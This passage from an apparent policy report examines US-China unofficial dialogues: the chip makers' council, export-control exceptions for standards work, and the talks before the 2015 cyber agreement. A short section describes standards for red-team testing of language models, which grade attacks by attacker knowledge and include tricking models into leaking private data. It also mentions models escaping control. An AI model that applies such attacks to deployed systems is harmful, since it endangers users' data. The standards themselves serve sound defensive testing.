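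Each year the council sends its recommendations to a linked meeting of officials, the Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors. *Semiconductors*, a page from the US trade representative's office, explains that an association can join the council only if its government has abolished chip tariffs or promised to do so quickly. China became an associate member of the officials' arrangement in September 2006, according to the US government's Trade Compliance Center.

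Few Track 2 bodies have such a regular route to officials, though China's government has not always used it. The Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors' *Chairman's Summary* (2015) lists five delegations at that year's session in San Francisco and none from China, although the recommendations discussed there came from a council meeting in Hangzhou. Chinese officials attended the 2024 session, according to the European Commission's *Commission chairs global semiconductor meeting* (2024).

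Contact between the companies has been steadier. The council held its thirtieth annual meeting in 2026, so it has met every year since 1997, including during the pandemic and every round of American export controls. A preparatory committee meets between the annual meetings. Circuits Assembly's *Meeting of Semiconductor Associations from Around the World Underscores Importance* describes one of the committee's sessions in Xiamen, for which the American association made its first trip to China since the pandemic began.

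### What the council settled

The council's oldest cause is tariffs. In 2006 the governments agreed to abolish duties on multichip integrated circuits, which combine several chips in one package. China was not part of that deal, and USTR was still trying to bring it in some years later. A wider agreement at the World Trade Organization in 2015 removed tariffs on many newer chips. But in 2019 the council asked for an end to new duties that "one country" had put on certain chips, without naming the country.

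The World Semiconductor Council reported progress on encryption in years when US-China relations were bad. Almost every modern chip contains some encryption, and governments often require approval before companies can import or sell it. The council wants those approvals to follow international standards and treat foreign companies fairly. Its *WSC Joint Statement* (2025), adopted in Qingdao, reports that some foreign companies had recently become members of the cryptography working group of TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Foreign companies had also gained better access to the group in 2023 and 2024.

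For years, the council had asked governments for open procedures, and it credits the governments' exchanges on encryption with increasing transparency. It doesn't explain who persuaded the Chinese committee, and Beijing had its own reasons to make foreign chip companies feel welcome while Washington was telling them to sell less to China. Still, the committee made a specific concession on a sensitive subject, as the industry had asked Chinese officials to do through a regular channel.

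The members could act on the environment without waiting for governments. In 1999 the original associations promised to cut their emissions of perfluorocompounds, powerful greenhouse gases used in chip making, by at least 10 per cent by 2010. They achieved 32 per cent. In 2011 the Chinese association joined the next pledge, to cut emissions per area of silicon by 30 per cent by 2020. By 2018 emissions per area had fallen by 18 per cent, but total emissions had risen by 18 per cent because the industry had grown.

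The current goal is to raise the industry's reduction rate for these gases from 82.6 per cent in 2022 to 85 per cent by 2030. The improvement is modest, but the six associations measure it in the same way and pool their figures. They have also agreed on a common formula for how much water a factory reuses. Such work requires companies to share factory data, which they will do if the figures are aggregated so that nobody can learn a rival's secrets.

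Subsidies have been harder. In 2017 the governments adopted guidelines written by the council, under which support for chip makers should be transparent and not distort trade. The industry and governments then jointly reviewed 42 support programmes and started on 12 more. In 2026, however, the officials gave no sign that they would hold their usual workshop on the subject. The council noted that the officials disagreed about what counted as a support programme, and that only governments could resolve this.

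### What it could not touch

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List. One week later the World Semiconductor Council met in Xiamen. Its chairman was Zhao Haijun of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chip maker, which Washington added to the same list in December 2020. The council's statement covers counterfeit chips, patent lawsuits and the sourcing of minerals, but does not mention export controls (World Semiconductor Council, 2019).

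The Geneva statement, issued seven years later and after many more restrictions, also didn't mention export controls. It called on governments to make trade predictable and said that government policies had in some cases made supply chains more vulnerable. JEITA's summary of the meeting for Japanese readers was slightly more direct, listing trade friction among the industry's problems.

The council stayed silent on export controls because it adopts statements by agreement among six associations, and the American one could hardly sign a protest against its own government's national security policy alongside Chinese companies the policy was meant to restrain. The council's founding agreement also binds it to respect the laws of each member's country. Leaving export controls out allowed the members to keep working on encryption and emissions, but the council could do nothing about the largest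 dispute in the industry.

Members of the World Semiconductor Council have fought over export controls outside the council. After the United States restricted more than 140 additional Chinese organisations in December 2024, the China Semiconductor Industry Association accused Washington of violating "the spirit of the World Semiconductor Council (WSC) charter" and urged caution in buying American chips. CSET's *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions*, a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that the Communist Party controls all such associations and therefore interprets their coordinated protests as the leadership's view. If that is right, the Chinese delegation to the council is closer to its government than the American one, which regularly lobbies against official policy.

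### The 2021 working group on trade restrictions

The two chip associations once announced a separate channel for discussing export controls, a subject the council avoided. In January 2021 the American association asked the new president, Joe Biden, to reconsider his predecessor's restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Chip Group Calls for Rethink of Trump-Era China Prohibitions* (2021). On 11 March the Chinese association said that the two had set up a working group to discuss export controls, supply chain security and encryption.

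Under the plan, ten companies from each side would meet twice a year to exchange news of their governments' policies and draft recommendations, according to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. The meetings would be online at first because of the pandemic. SMIC's shares rose by 10 per cent in Hong Kong after the announcement, Zhou reported in *US and China set up semiconductor working group to ease tension* for the South China Morning Post.

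The American association described the group much more cautiously, telling Zhou that it would share public information about general trade matters and was not about easing export controls. Both descriptions could be accurate, because members can discuss a published regulation without trying to change it. But the Chinese association had promised policy proposals, which the American association did not mention. KrASIA's *China and US chip industries come together to discuss trade* noted that the announcement didn't name the companies or give dates for the meetings.

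There is no public record of the group meeting. It may have held one or two private video calls, since the American association described it as part of its regular dialogue with foreign counterparts. An unnamed source told Huanqiu that the group had only just started and wanted more companies to join. Any meetings that followed produced no published recommendations or visible change in policy.

In October 2022 the US government introduced far stricter controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. In its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), the Semiconductor Industry Association said it understood the goal of national security and asked the government to keep the rules targeted and work with other countries to "level the playing field". American companies did not want to lose Chinese customers to Dutch and Japanese competitors who were free to sell.

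An allied approach was the worst outcome for the Chinese association. In February 2023 it protested against reports that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed on joint controls, according to TechNode's *China Semiconductor Industry Association says US sanctions could destroy industry* (2023). The two associations shared an interest in fewer restrictions, but their interests diverged once restrictions were certain. A working group could have explained this divergence to both sides but could not have removed it.

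The American association still talks to Chinese organisations. In December 2025 its president, John Neuffer, and member companies such as Qualcomm met a delegation from the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade. Asia News Network's *China, US bolster semi-conductor cooperation in high-level talks* (2025), which relies on the Chinese side's statement, reports that they exchanged views on stable supply chains but mentions no agreement. They met about five weeks after Trump and Xi had eased the trade war in South Korea, so the companies seem to have followed the leaders in this case.

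### Huawei and the IEEE

On 22 May 2019, days after the Huawei listing, the IEEE told its volunteers not to use Huawei staff as editors or reviewers for its journals. The IEEE is a worldwide society of engineers that publishes journals, runs conferences and writes standards. Because it is a New York corporation, it has to obey American export rules everywhere.

Peer review was a problem because reviewers read papers before publication, so the exemption for published information might not apply. Penalties for breaking the rules include large fines and prison sentences.

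Leading Chinese scientists protested, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees*. On 31 May, the US government clarified that the controls did not apply to the society's publishing, and the IEEE lifted the restriction at once. Its president later apologised in IEEE Spectrum, the society's magazine, for "any miscommunication" and said there had never been a total ban on Huawei's employees. The protests probably made the matter more urgent, but the government's reply looks decisive, because the IEEE had already asked for clarification and changed its policy when it received a legal answer.

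According to the IEEE's new guidance of 2 June (IEEE, 2019), the rules allowed Huawei's staff to speak at open conferences, review papers, vote in leadership meetings and join technical email lists with public archives. The guidance did not cover private conversations about technology, and the IEEE advised people to ask their own lawyers about them. The law was therefore least restrictive for public exchanges, whereas unofficial dialogues on AI are usually private because participants prefer it.

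### How the standards exceptions work

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different companies work together. Engineers write it by proposing solutions, criticising one another's proposals and revising the text until nearly everyone accepts it. An American engineer who explained an unpublished radio technique in front of Huawei staff ran the same legal risk as the IEEE.

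On 22 May 2019, six days after it added Huawei to the Entity List, the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that covered work on 5G standards. In August it published guidance on standards meetings. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, replaced that guidance in June 2020 with a broader rule, *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020). This rule was the first lasting exception for standards work.

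It widened the exception twice.

| Date | Who could receive the technology | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Technology under the lightest controls, shared in a recognised standards organisation to help write or revise a standard |
| September 2022 | Most organisations on the Entity List | Lightly controlled technology and software, plus some encryption, if participants intend to publish the standard |
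| July 2024 | In principle any participant, because the controls no longer apply | Certain technology and software, released for a standard that is or will be public |

"Lightly controlled" items are those that do not appear on the department's control list and those that the list restricts only for counter-terrorism reasons. An engineer can use the exception to discuss how a phone should signal to a mast, but not to hand over the design of an advanced chip.

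The first version did not reassure companies. It named only Huawei, although other Chinese organisations on the Entity List attended the same meetings. Lawyers also worried about its definition of a standards organisation, because standards bodies follow different procedures. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) told the bureau that the Entity List had particularly affected its members because so many of them helped write standards. When the department announced the second version in 2022, it acknowledged that the first had left companies uncertain, HSToday reported.

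Even the second version of the exception did not cover the provisions under which the department had listed more than 400 organisations since June 2020. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), an engineer in a standards meeting often does not know which company another participant works for. A cautious American company could therefore only tell its staff to say less. The bureau reports that companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies and that some organisers began to avoid holding meetings in the United States.

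The third version solved this by changing what the regulations cover, which made the recipient's identity much less important. Under the earlier exceptions, a release of technology remained subject to the controls but did not need a licence. The law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024) explains that the 2024 rule took qualifying releases outside the regulations.

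Much of the evidence for the damage comes from companies that wanted looser rules, and the bureau gives no count of the meetings Americans missed or the proposals they withheld. But the department had little reason to exaggerate the harm its own policy did, and it would not have rewritten the rule twice if the rule had caused no problems.

The exceptions are also a rare case of a government changing its export controls so that American and Chinese engineers could keep working together. When the bureau changed the rules, it cited formal comments from American companies and associations but did not mention any dialogue between Americans and Chinese. People who want to protect such contact may achieve more by lobbying their own government than by asking the other side for help.

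### Why mobile standards stayed global

Huawei and its American rivals continued to write a single set of mobile standards, which the rules alone don't explain. Most of the work takes place in 3GPP, a partnership of seven standards organisations, including one from the United States and one from China. 3GPP posts its members' proposals and drafts on the internet, so much of the work was lawful even before the exceptions.

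Companies also had strong commercial reasons to stay in the standards bodies. For 3G mobile networks, China promoted its own standard alongside the Western ones, and manufacturers had to build for several systems. A single standard lets them sell the same phone almost everywhere. The owner of a patented technique included in the standard can also collect royalties from every manufacturer that uses it, as Qualcomm and Huawei both do. A company that leaves gives up its chance to influence the next version of the standard.

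The US government never tried to expel Huawei from standards work. In 2020 the Commerce Department said it wanted American companies to contribute to this work "despite Huawei's pervasive participation", according to the International Trade Compliance Update, a legal newsletter. The department had concluded that an American boycott would leave the standards to Huawei.

These incentives are weaker in AI. Two phones must follow the same standard to make a call, but an American chatbot can work without exchanging any signals with a Chinese one. A developer also earns no royalties when others adopt its test for dangerous behaviour. AI companies would mainly join such work to win customers' trust, satisfy regulators or prevent a rival from writing the rules, and none of these goals requires a single global standard.

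### AI standards at ISO and the IEC

SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the main international committee on AI standards. The two organisations created it in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. It held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, under a chairman who then worked for Huawei. That arrangement would have been much more awkward after May 2019, when the United States restricted exports to Huawei.

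The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have a written policy, make named people responsible, assess risks and effects on the public, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. Independent auditors can then certify that the organisation meets the standard. Companies in both the US and China have been certified, including Anthropic, which announced its certification in January 2025.

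An auditor checks whether a company has a process to identify and handle risks, but the standard does not set how dangerous a model may be or which tests it must pass. Two developers could both hold the certificate even if one refuses to release a model that can break into banks and the other publishes such a model for anyone to download. The certificate shows only that a company has people and procedures to consider the dangers that the US-China dialogue is meant to cover.

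In 2025 the committee added a guide to assessing the effects of AI systems and a standard for auditors. These should make certificates from different countries easier to compare. Neither contains the early-warning thresholds or red lines that scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed, and no such standard had publicly emerged from the committee by the end of 2026.

The chip and telecoms cases suggest that this committee could still help with a narrower task, such as bringing American and Chinese engineers together to write a common format for AI incident reports. That work would be similar to the chip makers' agreement on a formula for water reuse. The 2024 exception might also let American engineers discuss lightly controlled testing methods with staff of listed organisations such as Zhipu, provided that everyone meant to publish the result.

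That last condition is a serious obstacle for tests of the most dangerous abilities. These tests should not be fully public because they can leak capabilities. A standards committee could publish the general procedure and leave out the test questions, but the exception protects only open work, so companies would need another legal basis to compare the sensitive part.

### The World Digital Technology Academy

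In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva organisation founded in 2023, published two AI security standards with contributors from leading US and Chinese companies. It released them at an event alongside a session of a UN commission. The academy has links with the UN, but the UN did not adopt the standards, and the academy lacks the established national membership of ISO and the IEC.

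One standard covers applications built on generative AI, such as a customer-service assistant connected to a company's files. It calls for testers to examine each part of the application in turn, including the underlying model, the database, users' instructions and how answers are handled. Staff of Nvidia and Meta helped write the standard.

The other standard, written by employees of the Chinese company Ant Group, covers large language models themselves. It sorts attacks into four levels by how much the attacker knows, from random attempts to attacks by someone who can see inside the model. Testers run sets of these attacks and record how often they succeed. Reviewers of the standards came from US and Chinese companies, including Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Tencent.

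This was a rare case of American and Chinese AI specialists endorsing the same technical method, a few weeks before the unproductive official session in Geneva. It shows that specialists from both countries can agree on how to attack a model in a test. But an employee's authorship does not commit the employer to anything, and the standards are voluntary. They mainly cover ordinary security problems, such as tricking a model into revealing private data, and include little about models that escape human control.

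Neither government is known to require these tests, and there is little public evidence that American frontier developers report results against them. Ant Group has an obvious reason to use a method its own staff wrote. The chip makers' council can cite yearly emissions figures as evidence that its members apply the common method, but no comparable figures have appeared for the academy's standards.

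The academy published another standard later in 2024, on AI supply chain security, and one in July 2025 on testing AI agents while they run. Ant Group, Tsinghua University and China Telecom led the work on agents. Some foreign universities and companies took part, but the prominent American developers were less visible than in 2024. In 2026 attention moved to other bodies, including the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which has its own plans for standards.

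### Competition by other means

Critics object that standards work is just another form of rivalry, in which each country tries to write its own companies' methods into rules that everyone else must follow. The American government's documents support this view, and nobody in Washington defended the exceptions as a way to build trust with China. The bureau's 2024 rule describes obstacles to American participation as a threat to national security and warns that other countries are "racing to replace" American leadership. The American National Standards Institute's *Updated Commerce Rule Reinforces US Leadership and Participation in Global Standards* (2024) likewise presents the change as good for the country's security and economy.

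AI standards could give the makers of closed or open models a commercial advantage, much as mobile patents earn money for the companies that hold them.

But rivalry has also kept people taking part in standards bodies. The bureau concluded that the danger of leaving them "far outweighs" the risk of sharing a little lightly controlled technology with listed companies. This reason for contact is durable because it rests on self-interest rather than good relations. Engineers working on mobile standards kept agreeing on specifications through years when their governments agreed on very little.

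Some of the chip makers' results are also hard to call a victory for either country. A common way to measure greenhouse gases gives nobody a military advantage. China made a concession by admitting foreign companies to its cryptography group, but Chinese exporters also benefit if foreign buyers trust encryption that outsiders have examined. National interests conflict less over standards that only define or measure something than over standards that decide which products may be sold.

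The distinction is not always stable, because a definition can acquire consequences later. If governments began to penalise companies for every reportable AI incident, the definition of an incident would become as contentious as a tariff. American and Chinese engineers would therefore find it easier to agree on a definition now, while the two governments have not yet said what their incident channel is for.

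## Cybersecurity: unofficial talks before the 2015 agreement

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. By then, Americans and Chinese had been holding unofficial talks about the internet for eight years. The case is useful for judging such talks because the agreement was specific and there has been a decade to see whether it worked.

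### Two early channels

The US-China Internet Industry Forum was the oldest channel. Microsoft and the Internet Society of China, an industry body, first held it in Seattle in November 2007. The second forum, in Shanghai a year later, drew more than 150 company representatives and other experts, according to a cable from the U.S. Consulate in Shanghai, *U.S.-China Internet Industry Forum Emphasizes Cooperation* (2008). Cai Mingzhao, a vice minister in the State Council Information Office, said there that 77 per cent of online attacks in China and half of its junk mail came from abroad. The American consul general criticised Beijing for trying to control what people could read and write online. Several Chinese participants praised her speech, and a Shanghai website published an article about it that later disappeared.

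Microsoft's Passman (2010) explained in *The Fourth US-China Internet Industry Forum* that the forum combined public speeches with off-the-record discussions among executives, officials and academics, which made it closer to Track 1.5 than to the business meeting its name suggests. The secrecy drew political criticism when the forum came to Washington in December 2011. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the organisers kept the press out and that Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman, called it a mistake for Americans to take part alongside China's censors. Craig Mundie of Microsoft, who later led the American team in an AI dialogue, opened the sixth forum in Beijing and said that the organisers had "built up a lot of trust" in five years. That may be true of the participants, but Mundie did not name any policy that had changed as a result.

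In 2009, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing, started a second channel that dealt more directly with national security. Officials responsible for cybersecurity in both countries attended, according to a joint statement quoted in Rosenzweig's *US-China Cyber Dialogue*. The participants discussed rules for states and how to communicate in a crisis. They also worked through hypothetical cyberattacks, as the military AI teams later did with hypothetical accidents.

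Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, attended the June 2012 round. His *U.S. and China in Cyberspace* describes two sides with incompatible demands. The Americans wanted China to stop stealing intellectual property, while the Chinese wanted the United States to stop militarising cyberspace and trying to dominate it. The Chinese also asked why Washington had never responded to a code of conduct that China, Russia and two other states had circulated at the United Nations.

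The round exposed some misunderstandings. The State Department had bought advertisements, but American newspapers reported that it had hacked al-Qaeda websites in Yemen. The Chinese cited the story as evidence of American attacks, and at least one of their analysts seemed to treat everything in the American press as government policy.

The participants agreed that limiting the use of cyber weapons was in both countries' interests. They did not agree on any limit to espionage, according to Lemos (2012), in *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying*. The think tanks had therefore made the least progress on commercial theft, the subject of the presidents' promise three years later.

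### Why spam came first

The EastWest Institute, a non-profit based in New York, formed a joint team of about 30 experts with the Internet Society of China to work on spam rather than espionage. Karl Rauscher, who led the Americans, said in Dark Reading's *U.S., China Team To Fight Spam* that the two countries distrusted each other and needed to start where they clearly wanted the same thing. He hoped that working on spam would lead to work on more important subjects.

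Spam suited this purpose because it was a nuisance to both countries. It made up about 90 per cent of all email, and network companies had to pay to carry and filter it. It also spread viruses and financed fraud. The Chinese experts compared it to a mouse in the street, which everyone hates. Engineers could also explain how they blocked junk mail without revealing much about their country's cyber weapons, and many of them already worked on the problem at companies such as Tencent, China Telecom, Google and AT&T.

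Even so, the subject was not entirely free of politics. In the team's joint report, *Fighting Spam to Build Trust*, Rauscher and Zhou (2011) recall that the Chinese side initially talked about messages that might cause "social instability", along with pornography and viruses. An American who agreed to count messages that might cause "social instability" as spam would have been endorsing censorship. The team instead defined spam by four features that do not depend on what the message says: the recipient did not ask for it, it is sent in large numbers, it goes to many people, and it is electronic.

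The team held about 50 meetings, in person and online. To choose its recommendations, it had each side score possible measures separately. The Chinese rated how well a measure would work in theory and in practice, and the Americans rated how desirable and how effective it would be. The team kept a measure only if it scored above the midpoint on all four scales. This prevented either side from pushing through an idea the other disliked, although it probably also eliminated some of the bolder ideas.

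The report recommended a regular forum in which network and email companies from both countries would work together against spam. It also recommended 46 practices for companies and governments to adopt voluntarily. For example, businesses that send bulk mail should register with their email provider. Providers should remove spam as close to its source as possible, since every later step costs more, and should send complaints about it across the border to the company whose network it came from.

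Rauscher and Zhou also listed ways to measure success, including new points of contact, less spam from both countries and the closure of botnets, the networks of infected computers that send much of the world's spam. But they set no targets, and neither organisation appears to have published an evaluation.

It would have been hard to do one. The report compared five industry rankings and found that they disagreed about which countries sent the most spam. China had also improved before the report came out. *China Slides Out of Spam Top 12* (Barrett, 2010) cites figures from the security company Sophos showing that China sent only 1.9 per cent of the world's spam in the first quarter of 2010 and ranked 15th, while the United States ranked first with more than 13 per cent. A further fall after 2011 might have been a continuation of that trend.

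The project introduced people who needed to know each other. Michael O'Reirdan, chairman of an international industry group against email abuse, told Dark Reading that the institute could reach Chinese internet providers that his members had struggled to contact. The Chinese team leader, Zhou Yonglin, also ran the operations department of China's national computer emergency team, which handles cyber incidents, so an American engineer who met him through the project knew whom to call about a botnet.

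### The suspension of May 2014

Official talks followed slowly. In May 2012 the two governments agreed to discuss the military side of cybersecurity, and in 2013 they set up a Cyber Working Group. Austin and Gady, in *Cyber Detente Between the United States and China*, credit Track 2 with "very useful preparatory work" before the May 2012 agreement, but their publisher, the EastWest Institute, does this kind of work itself. A history in China-US Focus also lists the unofficial talks among the forerunners of the 2013 agreement, but only as one of several influences, alongside almost a decade of UN discussions, a decade of work in APEC and a 2011 statement by the two presidents.

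The working group lasted about a year. On 19 May 2014, the US Justice Department announced charges against five officers of the People's Liberation Army for hacking American companies. The United States had never before charged another government's personnel with this kind of commercial spying. Beijing suspended the working group at once. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the charges a fabrication and accused Washington of lacking sincerity about dialogue.

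Chinese security specialists expected the unofficial talks to suffer too. In *Suspension of cyber group will affect Sino-US talks* (Cao, 2014), one said it was a bad time for such institutes to hold conferences. Another thought most Chinese institutes would wait to see how the case developed.

The industry forum recovered within seven months. In December 2014 it drew more than 150 officials, business leaders and academics, including Catherine Novelli, a US under secretary of state (China Daily, 2014). It is less clear whether the think-tank talks also continued through the suspension. CSIS and CICIR had held six formal rounds when they issued their joint statement and reached the tenth in January 2017, but the published accounts do not date the rounds in between.

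The suspension affected only one working group, so the two countries still had links other than the forum. In November 2014 their defence ministries signed memorandums on avoiding military accidents. Cybersecurity came up at the governments' annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue in June 2015, according to China Digital Times' *U.S., China Pledge Cyber “Code of Conduct”* (2015).

### The weeks before Xi's visit

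US pressure on Beijing grew in 2015. In April, Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of foreigners involved in serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. In June, the public learned of a breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records. By late summer, officials were telling reporters that they were preparing sanctions.

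Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, visited China at the end of August. She threatened sanctions against at least 25 Chinese companies, according to unnamed American and Chinese sources in *U.S. threat of sanctions against Chinese firms leads to cybersecurity agreement* (2015). Xi then sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington from 9 to 12 September. According to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (Obama, 2015), Meng met Rice, the homeland security secretary and the FBI director, and his delegation also met officials from the State, Treasury and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies.

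The talks ended with an all-night session. According to Fortune (2015), an unnamed official called the result "substantial agreement", and the Americans decided to hold back the sanctions to avoid spoiling Xi's visit. On 16 September Obama still told business leaders that his government was preparing measures against China. Nine days later he and Xi announced their agreement.

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intention of giving companies a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes, which both countries wanted to continue, so it would probably have allowed the break-in at the personnel office. The US director of national intelligence said he kind of saluted the hackers for it.

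### What brought the agreement about

The threat of sanctions seems the most likely main cause of the agreement. Rice reportedly made the threat in late August, Xi's envoy arrived within two weeks, and the two sides reached agreement before Xi's visit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* concluded that the threat "seemed to have worked". The EastWest Institute's 2016 assessment, *China-U.S. Relations in Cyberspace*, more cautiously concluded that the agreement appeared to have had some effect in combination with the threat. The institute's view is persuasive because it convened unofficial talks and had good reason to credit them instead.

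This account is open to some doubt, because much of it comes from unnamed American officials, who would have liked to look tough, and no negotiator on either side has given a full public account of the all-night session. Xi may also have found the promise easy to make, because he partly wanted to stop the activity anyway. He was already bringing the armed forces' hackers under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain.

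The United Nations contributed a different part of the text. Since 2004 the General Assembly had set up small groups of government experts on cybersecurity, and both countries had members in the groups that reported in 2013 and 2015. The 2013 report recognised that international law applies in cyberspace. The 2015 report added voluntary norms, including one against damaging another state's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Obama and Xi welcomed the 2015 report and promised to promote norms of this kind. But the UN experts had not adopted a rule against commercial theft, so the agreement's central promise could not have come from them.

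Comparing each part of the agreement with its history gives a fairer idea of what unofficial talks could have added.

| Part of the 2015 agreement | Earlier history |
|---|---|
| No state theft of trade secrets for companies | An American demand that the think tanks discussed without agreement |
| Joint work on norms for states | UN expert reports of 2013 and July 2015 |
| Help with each other's cybercrime investigations | Chinese participants named crime as a possible area of cooperation in June 2012 |
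| Regular talks between ministers | The suspended working group of 2013 |
| A hotline | The main lesson Segal took from the June 2012 round was the need for official contacts in a crisis |

The hotline is the idea most likely to have come from the unofficial talks. Officials were present in 2012 when the participants discussed the problem, and the governments adopted something similar three years later. However, the two countries already had at least two hotlines in 2012. The participants were confused about the number, and the Americans considered the lines useless. Officials could have concluded from their own experience that they needed a better one.

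CSIS and CICIR said in a joint statement, issued while the official talks were still at an early stage, that their agreements had "directly promoted cybersecurity cooperation between the two countries". Rosenzweig quotes the claim without any example to support it. A Chinese scholar at a Carnegie Endowment discussion in 2012 made the more modest claim that Track 2 would help to build norms from the bottom up. The unofficial talks may have done some of that by making each side's arguments familiar. But they did not prevent the 2014 suspension of the official cyber dialogue, which resumed only after 16 months, when Washington threatened to punish Chinese companies.

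The American charges ended the working group, but they also showed Beijing that Washington would act publicly against Chinese hackers. That made the later threat of sanctions more believable.

### Did the hacking fall?

Commercial security companies have the best public data on this question. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (June 2016) reviewed nearly three and a half years of activity by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or worked in China's interests. It counted a "compromise" whenever a group entered a victim's network from outside. The data came from FireEye's investigations for hacked companies, its monitoring of customers' networks, and its security products.

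The analysts found 262 compromises, of which 182 affected networks of American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries or territories. The number of active compromises began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents' agreement. It dropped further just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one point in a longer change, which it attributed to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from the American government.

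Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that breaches had fallen by 90 per cent in two years. The published study shows the decline in a monthly chart but doesn't include that figure. Sanger's *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (2016) reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed with the study that the change was linked to Xi's own policies.

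FireEye's count covered only its customers and the groups it tracked, so hackers who became better at hiding would appear to have stopped. The company also had a stake in the explanation for the fall. Its Mandiant unit had exposed a Chinese army hacking group in 2013. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* reported that Kevin Mandia, the unit's founder and by then FireEye's chief executive, named that exposure and the 2014 charges as reasons for the fall.

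The intrusions continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, for example, three of them entered the networks of four firms that make chips or the chemicals used in chips. FireEye did not see them take any data.

It is hard to tell whether such cases broke the agreement, because proving a violation would require showing that the Chinese government knew about the theft and wanted to help a company. One group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company, and those files could help either an army or a competitor. Laura Galante, FireEye's head of threat intelligence, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was hard to tell whether intruders worked for the state and whether their motives were economic. She was more confident that the volume of stolen data had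 fallen.

The promise seemed to hold reasonably well for a while. The G20 countries endorsed the same rule, and China made a parallel commitment to Australia in April 2017. As late as April 2018, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018) found fairly limited evidence of Chinese intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement's terms, but it warned that those terms left a large grey zone.

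By then, the American government was reaching a harsher conclusion. In March 2018, the US trade representative's office reported that China was still hacking American companies for commercial secrets, and it repeated the finding in November. In December, prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general said this activity violated China's promise.

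These findings came during a trade war, when the US government wanted reasons to impose tariffs, but the criminal charges described specific break-ins in some detail. Commercial hacking most likely fell between 2014 and 2016 but never ended, then became more serious again as relations worsened. The agreement probably didn't start this quieter period, though it may have prolonged it.

### What happened to the hotline and the ministers' dialogue

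The hotline was for cases in which one country had asked the other to investigate an attack and got no useful answer. A senior official could then use it to take the matter higher. Loretta Lynch, the attorney general, and Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary, described it as a way to handle urgent issues the two sides had not otherwise resolved (Lynch and Johnson, in *Joint Statement*). Ministers were to meet twice a year to check how well the system worked.

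At first they largely kept to the timetable. The dialogue opened in Washington in December 2015, and the second round took place in Beijing in June 2016. Lynch and Johnson missed the second round to deal with a mass shooting in Orlando, according to The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016). They returned for the third round in Washington on 7 December 2016, a few weeks before the Obama administration left office.

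The most practical result was an email address. The two governments took almost nine months to set it up, and some observers mocked them for it. Segal reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017) that Chinese participants at a CSIS-CICIR meeting in January 2017 said the address had handled more than 2,000 incidents, mostly botnets, fake websites and security holes in real websites. The figure comes only from the Chinese side, and nobody has published a list of the cases. Still, it suggests that technical staff used the address for routine problems, much like those in the 2011 spam report.

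There is no comparable evidence that the hotline ever resolved a serious dispute. If the AI incident channel took as long to set up as the email address did, it would open around June 2027.

The Trump administration replaced the ministers' dialogue with a new one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. In October 2017 the two sides met and agreed to keep implementing the 2015 consensus, according to China Daily (2017). They do not appear to have held a second round. The arrangement had depended on ministers who wanted to meet. It had no permanent staff, and no treaty obliged their successors to continue.

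The think-tank talks outlasted Obama and Xi's arrangements. In January 2017, Chinese participants asked Segal whether Trump would continue the official dialogue. Segal hoped he would, and thought unofficial meetings would matter even more if he did not. *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal 2017) reports that CSIS and CICIR met again in November 2017, with officials from both governments present. By 2018, Washington was publicly accusing China of breaking its promise on commercial theft.

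## Nuclear weapons: scientists' contacts and their interruptions

American and Chinese scientists have discussed nuclear arms control since 1988, and some have taken part for decades. Their governments have never agreed with each other to limit their nuclear weapons. The case is a good test of whether long acquaintance between experts eventually leads to agreements. It also includes an espionage scandal that permanently closed one channel while others continued.

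### The Cold War model

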